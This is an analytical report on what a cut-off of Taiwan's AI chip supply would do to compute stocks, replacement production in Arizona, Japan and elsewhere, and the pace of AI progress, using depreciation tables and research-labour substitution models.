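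Some chips sit in warehouses because the local grid can't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A cut-off would probably ease this power shortage after a few months. Companies have planned buildings and grid connections for chips due in 2027, and if those chips never came, the power could go to the ones in storage. Cloud companies would have good reason to finish data centres they had already started, but little reason to begin new ones.

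Unsold chips would add very little computing power, because buyers are taking everything that chip designers can make. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on track to reach nearly $700 billion this year.

### How long the chips would last

A constant 5% loss is a rough simplification, because the risk of failure changes with age and many owners retire chips long before they break. Operators rarely publish failure rates, so analysts have to use estimates of service life instead. Epoch AI says the typical lifespan of an AI chip is probably three to six years, but that exact figures are disputed.

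This range is less alarming than it looks because most of the stock would be fairly new. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023 together. Sales were about 5 million in 2024 and 13 million in 2025, and would be about 33 million in 2026 on the trend above. Nearly 90% of the stock would therefore be less than two years old at the end of 2026.

The next table illustrates a complete cut-off from the start of 2027, using this age mix. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents and are based on the assumption that every chip stops working at the end of its last year.

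| End of year | Chips last three years | 5% lost each year | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| 2028 | 33 | 48 | 53 |
| 2029 | 0 | 45 | 52 |

The assumed lifespan makes only a modest difference if the cut-off lasts one year, but over three years it determines whether any AI compute is left. The three-year column is too pessimistic, since real failures would be spread out and operators can repair servers or reuse parts from broken ones. It still shows that the first two years are a poor guide to the third, because the huge 2026 cohort would age together.

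A cut-off would also give owners a reason to keep old chips for longer. They normally replace a working chip because a newer one does more computation for the same money and electricity, but after a cut-off there would be few newer chips to buy. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, an H100 in the United States costs about $1,000 a year to power and rents for over $15,000, so its owner would keep it running even if the rent fell by 90%. In a shortage the rent would be more likely to rise. Owners would then retire chips only when they failed beyond repair, which would push service lives towards the upper end of the range.

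Chips would also have to stay in frontier training for longer. For the leading designs that Epoch AI studied, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Nvidia released the first Blackwell chips in 2024, so at the median pace the last frontier models trained on them would normally come around 2028. Developers cut off from Taiwan's chips might have to rely on Blackwell well beyond that.

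### What the remaining chips could train

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times the operations each sustains per second times the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations per second, about half the peak 8-bit rate of an H100, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) performs about 8 × 10^26 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI.

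A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.2% of the world's stock of 53 million, and OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Losing all of Taiwan's chip supply would therefore not stop a leading developer from training a model of today's size. If the stock fell by 5% a year, the developer could still do so in 2028.

The largest training runs could even grow for a while. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the most powerful data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has been aiming for about 1.4 million at its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. A 90-day run that used all of them at 10^15 operations a second each would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, roughly 20 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

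Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would use up a 20-fold margin in less than two years, even if the owner of the largest site used the whole site for one run. They could then train for 180 days instead of 90, or link several data centres together, but each of these steps would increase the size of a run only once. Sustained growth at the old pace needs a growing supply of chips, so it would stop until deliveries resumed.

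Few developers could use the whole margin anyway. The largest sites already have other work, and a training run of 10^28 operations would take more than a million H100-equivalents away from it for three months.

### Training, experiments and customers

AI developers use their compute mainly to train final models, run experiments to find out what to train, and answer customers' requests (inference). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Other laboratories show a similar pattern.

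Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute. It uses 50 for customers and 50 for R&D, split between experiments (35) and final training runs (15). If its customers then need 50% more compute and no new chips arrive, serving them all would cut R&D from 50 units to 25. Keeping 15 units for final runs would leave 10 for experiments. If customer demand doubled instead, nothing would remain for R&D.

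Demand has recently been growing faster than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Better software lets the same chips serve more requests, but Axios found that usage was rising faster than efficiency. After a cut-off, a laboratory could not meet this demand for long and would have to raise prices, limit usage or move customers to smaller models.

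Prices in 2026 give some idea of what would happen. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rents had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, even though supply was still growing quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Counting Colossus 1 alone, that is up to $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, over three times the usual rent. The true premium is smaller because the deal includes some of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying well above the market price. A cut-off would cause a much larger shortage than the one behind these prices.

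High prices give a laboratory reasons both to cut training and to continue it. It has to pay rent for computing power, and customers bring in money immediately while a training run may take many months to pay off. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and could not keep that up without revenue. But a laboratory that can charge more per request can earn the same revenue with fewer chips, which frees some for research. A laboratory that stopped training would also risk losing its customers to a competitor with a better model.

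Final training runs would probably survive this contest, because they take a fairly small share of a laboratory's compute and produce the models it sells. Experiments look more exposed, because they use a lot of compute and managers can postpone them without breaking promises to customers. The case against cutting them is that when laboratories had the choice, they spent most of their R&D compute on experiments, presumably because experiments make the final runs better.

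Laboratories could also take compute from everyone else. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-supplied developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
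| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

That is a little under 40% of the 16 million then running, if installation takes three months. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the systems that choose posts and ads on social media, among other things.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's running AI compute in 2025. Even if they could rent every other AI chip in the world, their compute would grow only five- to sevenfold. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, so that is less than a year and a half of growth at its recent rate. In practice the limit would be much lower, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic's share has also probably risen since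 2025, which leaves less for them to rent.

Chip owners would have much of the say over who gets to use their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, so it would keep its existing chips for several years unless a government intervened. Smaller developers that rent by the hour have no such protection and would probably be the first to lose access as prices rose.

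## How quickly could factories outside Taiwan fill the gap?

Factories outside Taiwan could probably replace about 6% of the missing AI chips in the first year of a cut-off, 13% in the second and half in the fourth. These illustrative estimates are shares of the 83 million H100-equivalents that designers would otherwise sell in 2027, and they exclude China's own factories. They are very uncertain, partly because chip companies have moved wafer production abroad much faster than packaging.

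### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first chip factory (or fab) in Phoenix is the closest substitute for its plants in Taiwan, because it uses the same processes. Its 4 nm line has been in volume production since late 2024. The City of Phoenix, which has an interest in the project's success, says the line's yields are comparable to Taiwan's. The 4 nm process suits Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia has committed to buying chips from Arizona, as Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* also lists Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers.

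AI companies get only part of the output. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each wafer yields 500 to 1,000 of these small chips, that is roughly 8,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. TSMC describes the output of the whole Arizona campus only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. If the first fab processes 20,000 a month, Apple would use two-fifths to four-fifths of them. In a shortage, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for much of that capacity, because large AI processors bring in far more revenue per wafer.

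The second fab will make chips on the 3 nm process, which AI designers are moving to. TSMC is installing equipment there and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. The third fab will make 2 nm chips and a more advanced version, A16. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fab's equipment would start to arrive in September 2027. TSMC's target is volume production by the end of the decade, but *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese investment weekly, says the fab could contribute from 2028. Workers were preparing the site of the fourth fab in July, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December.

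These dates are uncertain. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) said the second fab would start 3 nm production in 2026. That fab is now about a year late. Construction had already begun when TSMC made that announcement, so the plant will have taken nearly five years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth fab would start production in 2031. But TSMC has more reason to hurry now that customers want more chips than it can make, and it recently moved the second fab's date slightly earlier.

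TSMC has yet to spend most of the $265 billion it has pledged to invest in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the money will pay for 12 plants. A 2 nm fab costs $25–35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. The pledge is more than four times the $60–64 billion that TSMC expects to spend on capital investment worldwide in 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, declined to give a firm schedule for the latest $100 billion on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and AP calls the total "aspirational". President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but a company spokesperson said it had not increased, according to The Straits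 Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

TSMC also plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张. About 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan, so TSMC's dependence on the island would fall only slowly.

### Samsung, Intel and Japan

Samsung already sells 2 nm chips made in South Korea, although analysts have questioned its yield. It is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, according to Jacobs. Tesla's order for its next chip, the AI6, is worth $16.5 billion, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*, and should give Samsung practice at raising its yield.

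Samsung is the only company outside Taiwan that both runs a foundry and makes HBM, including the base dies under the memory stacks. An AI chip designed for Samsung could reach a data centre without passing through Taiwan if Samsung also packaged it, but the leading AI chips are designed for TSMC.

Intel also has 2 nm-class chips on the market, but has made them mainly for its own products. It has announced a major expansion in Arizona and a possible $100 billion campus in Ohio. The US government took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in promised subsidies, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company and work with it on AI chips. These deals give Intel money and potential customers, but they don't prove it can make large AI processors for other firms at a good yield.

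Intel might be able to help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB technology connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it doesn't need the large interposer that CoWoS uses. In July, an analyst asked Wei about EMIB-T, a newer version that was attracting interest. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed the alternative. A chip designed for CoWoS would still need a new package design before Intel could assemble it.

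TSMC's first fab in Japan makes image sensors and other chips on older processes, but the company now plans to make 3 nm chips at its second fab there from 2028. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese start-up, has been aiming to begin 2 nm production in 2027, but it has never made chips in volume.

### Terafab

Elon Musk's Terafab, planned for Grimes County, Texas, could be the largest of these projects and is the least certain. SpaceX and Tesla have announced a first phase costing $16.8 billion, and total spending could reach $119 billion, according to Mint. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, Asianet Newsable reported in October.

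The companies still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending, according to a SpaceX filing cited by Zhang (2026) in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*. Intel joined the project in April and is due to provide its future 14A process. Musk confirmed in October that TSMC was in talks too, then said that his companies would run the plant themselves and TSMC might sublease part of it. A week later Wei insisted that any fab resulting from the talks "has got to be run by TSMC".

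Terafab would also do little for most AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* says it would supply only Musk's companies. It could help others indirectly if those companies stopped buying from TSMC and Samsung. But Terafab has no agreed operator or timetable, so it is unlikely to produce many chips before 2030.

### Why a factory is not enough

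Arizona's output still depends on packaging in Taiwan. Jacobs reports that the first Nvidia AI wafer made in Phoenix had to go there. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not said when it will open. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), citing TrendForce, says two packaging plants should start by 2028.

If a cut-off began in 2027, Arizona would be making dies that it could not turn into finished chips. Packaging companies elsewhere could take some of the work, most obviously Amkor, a US firm with large plants in South Korea, but also Samsung and Intel. TSMC decided this year to send more of its interposer work to outside firms, which will help if some of those firms operate outside Taiwan, but not if most of the work goes to ASE's Taiwanese plants.

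Memory should be less of a problem. South Korea's HBM factories would supply far fewer AI chips, so there would probably be more memory than packagers could use. However, a cut-off would stop production of the base dies that TSMC makes in Taiwan for the newest HBM, which Rubin GPUs use. Blackwell GPUs use the previous generation, HBM3E, whose base dies the memory companies make themselves. Blackwell is therefore a better emergency product than Rubin, and the first Arizona fab can already make it. This assumes that a war over Taiwan leaves South Korea's factories and ports working.

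Skilled people are harder to replace than memory. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and the company expects its first three fabs there to need 6,000. Many of the engineers who know how to raise yield work in Taiwan. The first fab could probably keep running a mature process without them. The second would be worse off, because a new production line needs experienced engineers most in its first months.

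A cut-off could also free some equipment, because toolmakers in other countries would have machines on order for Taiwanese fabs that could no longer receive them. Fabs elsewhere could take these machines if they had finished clean rooms to put them in. Few would be empty in early 2027, so the extra machines would help more in the third and fourth years than in the first.

### How long it takes to move a chip design

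Because engineers fit each design to one foundry's process, moving a large processor to another foundry takes four main steps. Companies rarely publish how long each step takes, so the durations below are rough.

| Step | What happens | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Engineers refit the circuits to the new foundry's rules, then check speed, power and heat | 6–18 months |
| Test production | The foundry makes the first wafers, engineers look for faults, and a second batch is often necessary | 4–8 months |
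| Qualification | The designer runs stress tests, and server makers and cloud companies test samples | 3–6 months |
| Ramp | The foundry assigns more machines to the chip and raises its yield | 6–12 months |

Together these steps take about 1.5 to 3.5 years. Companies can overlap some of them, for example by ordering wafers for volume production before the last tests are finished, but they risk having to scrap those wafers. A fault found late in testing can send a chip back to the first step.

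In July, Wei gave a longer estimate of about five years for changing foundry, because customers have to understand the technology, make test chips, work with the foundry and prepare capacity. TSMC benefits if its customers believe that leaving would be slow. The estimate also includes time to build capacity, which a customer moving to an existing production line could skip, so it is a better guide to how long it takes to build a new source of supply than to how long an emergency redesign would take.

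Moving a chip from TSMC's Taiwanese plants to its Arizona ones is much faster than redesigning it for Samsung or Intel, because the process is the same and the design barely changes. Customers still have to qualify their chips on the new line, as AMD has done with its fifth-generation EPYC server processors. In the first year of a cut-off, most replacement AI chips would probably be 4 nm designs that TSMC had already made in Arizona. Production of Rubin and other 3 nm chips would have to wait for the second Arizona fab. Redesigned chips from Samsung or Intel would be unlikely to arrive in large numbers before the end of the second year.

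### Policies that set the pace

The US government has used subsidies, tariffs and trade talks to bring chip production home. Under the 2022 CHIPS Act, it awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs. The grants would cover about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC planned to invest in those fabs.

The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. According to Jacobs, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick has told industry executives that companies should buy half their chips from US factories or face 100% tariffs on imports that don't comply. Lutnick also wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. Projects under way would raise US chipmaking capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that would still be only about 10% of world output. When Trump's term ends in January 2029, TSMC would have two Arizona fabs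 in volume production, or three if the most optimistic date holds. Lutnick's 50% target looks unachievable by then, at least for the most advanced chips.

The January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan offers Taiwanese chip companies relief from some US tariffs if they commit to producing in America. The U.S. Department of Commerce says it provides $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in "additional Taiwan investment" for the rest of the supply chain. Jacobs describes the second $250 billion as credit guarantees from the Taiwanese government and puts the companies' promises at around $150 billion. A guarantee helps a company borrow, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build. If the money brings packaging firms and chemical suppliers to Arizona, it could do more for the supply of AI chips than another fab.

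It is hard to say how much these policies have sped up TSMC's overseas expansion. The Commerce Department credits the January deal for TSMC's latest $100 billion pledge, while Wei emphasises demand from US customers. Both may explain the size of the pledge, but money probably isn't what limits the pace. TSMC says its overseas fabs will cut its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years, which is small against a margin of about 66%. Tariffs can lead TSMC to plan more fabs, but they can't make engineers install and tune equipment any faster.

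Taiwan's government also influences what its chipmakers build in other countries. It reviews large investments abroad, and since 2025 officials have described a policy of keeping overseas plants one or two process generations behind those on the island. TSMC has its own reasons to favour Taiwan. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company prioritises land in Taiwan for its newest process because production has to work closely with research and development.

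Arizona has lagged years behind Taiwan in adopting TSMC's newest processes, but the delay appears to be shrinking. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before Arizona is due to start. It began 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025, and Arizona could follow in 2028 at the earliest. The next process, A14, will enter volume production in 2028. TrendForce earlier cited a report that A14 would stay centred in Taiwan, but TSMC has since added it to its Arizona plans, without giving a date.

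This lag matters less for AI than it seems. AI chips usually use a process a generation or more behind the newest, because phone makers tend to adopt new processes first and yields are low at the start. A US plant one generation behind could still make most AI processors. A lag in packaging is more serious, because packaging connects an AI processor to the memory it needs to work.

### An estimate of the chips replaced

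This estimate assumes that a complete cut-off starts at the beginning of 2027, and that each fab outside Taiwan processes 20,000 wafers a month once it is fully running, with half of its output going to AI. With an 80% yield, a wafer again gives 48 working dies, enough for 24 GPUs that use two each. Assuming each GPU counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, roughly the figure for Blackwell, each wafer adds 60 H100-equivalents to the stock.

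In the first year, only one Arizona fab would be running. Because of the 16-week lead time, dies made in January would not ship as finished chips until late April. That leaves an average of about 7,000 wafers a month over the year, or 5 million H100-equivalents in total. In the second year, the second fab would add half its full output on average. The estimate assumes six plants by the fourth year, with four run by TSMC in Arizona, one by TSMC in Japan, and one by Samsung or Intel.

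| Year of the cut-off | Wafers a month for AI (range) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of 2027 plan (range) | Share of that year's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,000 (2,000–14,000) | 5 | 6% (2–12%) | 6% |
| Second | 15,000 (7,000–30,000) | 11 | 13% (6–26%) | 5% |
| Fourth | 60,000 (30,000–100,000) | 43 | 52% (26–87%) | 3% |

The low end of the first-year range reflects a possible shortage of packaging. If 15 packages fit on one interposer wafer, 7,000 wafers of processors a month would need about 11,000 interposer wafers. Based on press estimates, that is about a fifth of the capacity of all packagers other than TSMC, but many of their lines are in Taiwan. If most of the lines elsewhere could not handle Nvidia's designs, output would fall towards 2%. The high end assumes that packagers can keep up and that AI companies get all of the Arizona plant's capacity, which would probably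 require governments to give AI chips priority over phone chips.

The fourth-year figures are much less certain. They could be too low, because newer designs do more computation per wafer and companies might build faster in an emergency. They could also be too high if the new fabs struggle without engineers from Taiwan, or if fighting spreads to Japan and South Korea. A one-year delay at each plant would matter more than the exact number of wafers.

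The last column shows each year's output as a share of what designers would have sold if yearly additions had kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Factories outside Taiwan never catch up, and their share falls from 6% to 3% even though their output rises more than eightfold. Growth that fast would probably have slowed by 2030, so the true share would be higher. In the first year, 5 million new H100-equivalents would more than replace the 2.7 million lost if 5% of existing chips failed. At the low end of the range, only about 1.4 million would be added, and the total stock of chips would shrink slightly.

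## Would AI progress slow as much as chip supply?

AI progress would probably slow less than chip supply. A two-year cut-off would leave the world with about 14% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but would probably set AI progress back by only six months to a year and a half. Much of the recent progress has come from better methods, which would remain available if chip deliveries stopped. The length of the delay would depend on whether researchers could keep improving those methods without a growing supply of chips to test them on.

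### Where progress comes from

AI developers improve their models in three ways. They can train with more compute, find better algorithms (network designs, training procedures and data that get more out of the same compute), or let a finished model use more compute on each task, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers.

Outside estimates put the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope that implies tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one scale. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. On the same slope, halving a model's training compute would lower its score by only about 4.5 points. ChinaTalk's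 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this pattern to argue that US laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at small scale to tenfold for the whole process. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, algorithms account for just over half of the combined gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, puts their share at perhaps 60–80%.

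Anthropic's chief science officer went further on 4 December 2026, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the gain that extra compute can't explain, so if they overestimated Claude's compute growth, they underestimated its algorithmic progress. But Kaplan's figure excludes the experiments that come before training, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

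The third source, more compute per task, is hard to separate from better training. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and GPT-4o scored 127, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. The difference came from later training and longer reasoning. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, but nobody has published a reliable yearly growth rate for this source. Of the three sources, a cut-off would limit this one most directly, because longer reasoning uses the same chips that serve customers.

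### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Some researchers think that experiments limit the pace of algorithmic progress. A laboratory has to test a new idea before it risks a large training run on it, and the tests get more expensive as models grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this as an equation:

*yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

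*A* is the current quality of the algorithms and *E* is the compute used for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If β is above zero, a fixed amount of experiment compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains in *A*, so steady growth in *A* needs steady growth in *E*. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of task that AI agents can complete eventually grows half as fast too. That length had been doubling about every seven months.

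The three researchers checked one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size, and task length rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. That supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which the researchers' model assumes.

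Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Then they compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at different sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gave 352 times. Only developers who scale up get gains of this kind, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on chip supply could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

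Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352 figure is a long extrapolation. Their work also stops before the rise of reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

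Researchers on the other side expect AI systems to take over much of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that fixed compute would lower the returns to research, but lists several ways around this. Researchers could predict large-scale results from smaller experiments, run each experiment more efficiently, or choose approaches that need less compute. In principle, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers.

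Recent evidence from Anthropic gives this side some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (interval 1.3 to 3 times), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI's own contribution was the most likely explanation.

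Anthropic's total compute was growing quickly during this period, so the finding can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is most relevant to this question.

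An earlier METR experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and compared their results with those of human researchers. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the humans kept finding more.

### How well can researchers stand in for chips?

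Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output however much of the other is added. At zero, extra research labour achieves nothing without extra compute.

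Suppose a laboratory's compute stays fixed while AI systems multiply its research labour by 10 or 100. The table shows the illustrative effect on research output if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double output. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output 30-fold.

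In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first direct estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted towards compute.

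In their first model, which measured raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers was 2.58, making them strong substitutes. In the second, which measured how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, making them almost perfect complements. So whether AI progress would slow as much as chip supply depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

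The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, and they warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, which could help fill some of the gaps.

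In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's contribution to research makes progress speed up by itself, even with human staff and compute fixed, if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Fixed staff and compute are close to the situation in a cut-off. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

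The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms and research effort both grow threefold a year. If algorithms grow sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet speeding up by itself, but that AI's contribution is rising.

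### What a two-year cut-off would do

The next table applies both views to a complete two-year cut-off. It measures progress as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The assumed normal growth rates are fivefold a year for compute and sixfold a year for efficiency. Where experiments are the bottleneck, β and λ are set to 1, so algorithms improve by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. The delays show how far behind developers would be after two years, compared with no cut-off. All figures are illustrative.

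| What happens to algorithms | Improvement over two years | Delay if training compute stays flat | Delay if training compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments are the bottleneck, and laboratories halve them to serve customers | 2.8-fold | 20 months | 15 months |
| Experiments are the bottleneck, and their compute stays the same | 4.6-fold | 19 months | 13 months |
| AI researchers make up for the missing chips | 36-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
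| AI researchers double the pace, with or without a cut-off | 1,300-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

The last column assumes that a leading developer uses existing chips for larger runs, at the expense of customers or experiments.

The most plausible range is about six to 18 months. The first row is probably too pessimistic for leading laboratories, which could rent chips from other companies before halving their experiments. The last row assumes the faster pace METR saw at Anthropic would continue without growth in compute, which nobody has tested. The estimate also leaves out longer reasoning, which would become harder to offer to customers.

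Assuming slower algorithmic progress would not change the range much. If algorithms normally improved threefold a year, the second row's 19 months would stay the same and the third row's 11 months would become 14. The length of the cut-off matters far more. After four years with flat training compute, the delay would be about 3.4 years if experiments were the bottleneck, but only 1.9 years if AI researchers made up for the missing chips.

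### Forecasts and wartime spending

Published forecasts offer little help in estimating how much a cut-off would slow AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled a slowdown in which OpenAI's compute follows the company's own projections and grows more slowly from about 2028. This delays AI agents that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. A cut-off would be a much larger shock, but in their model AI researchers also cannot make up for missing compute.

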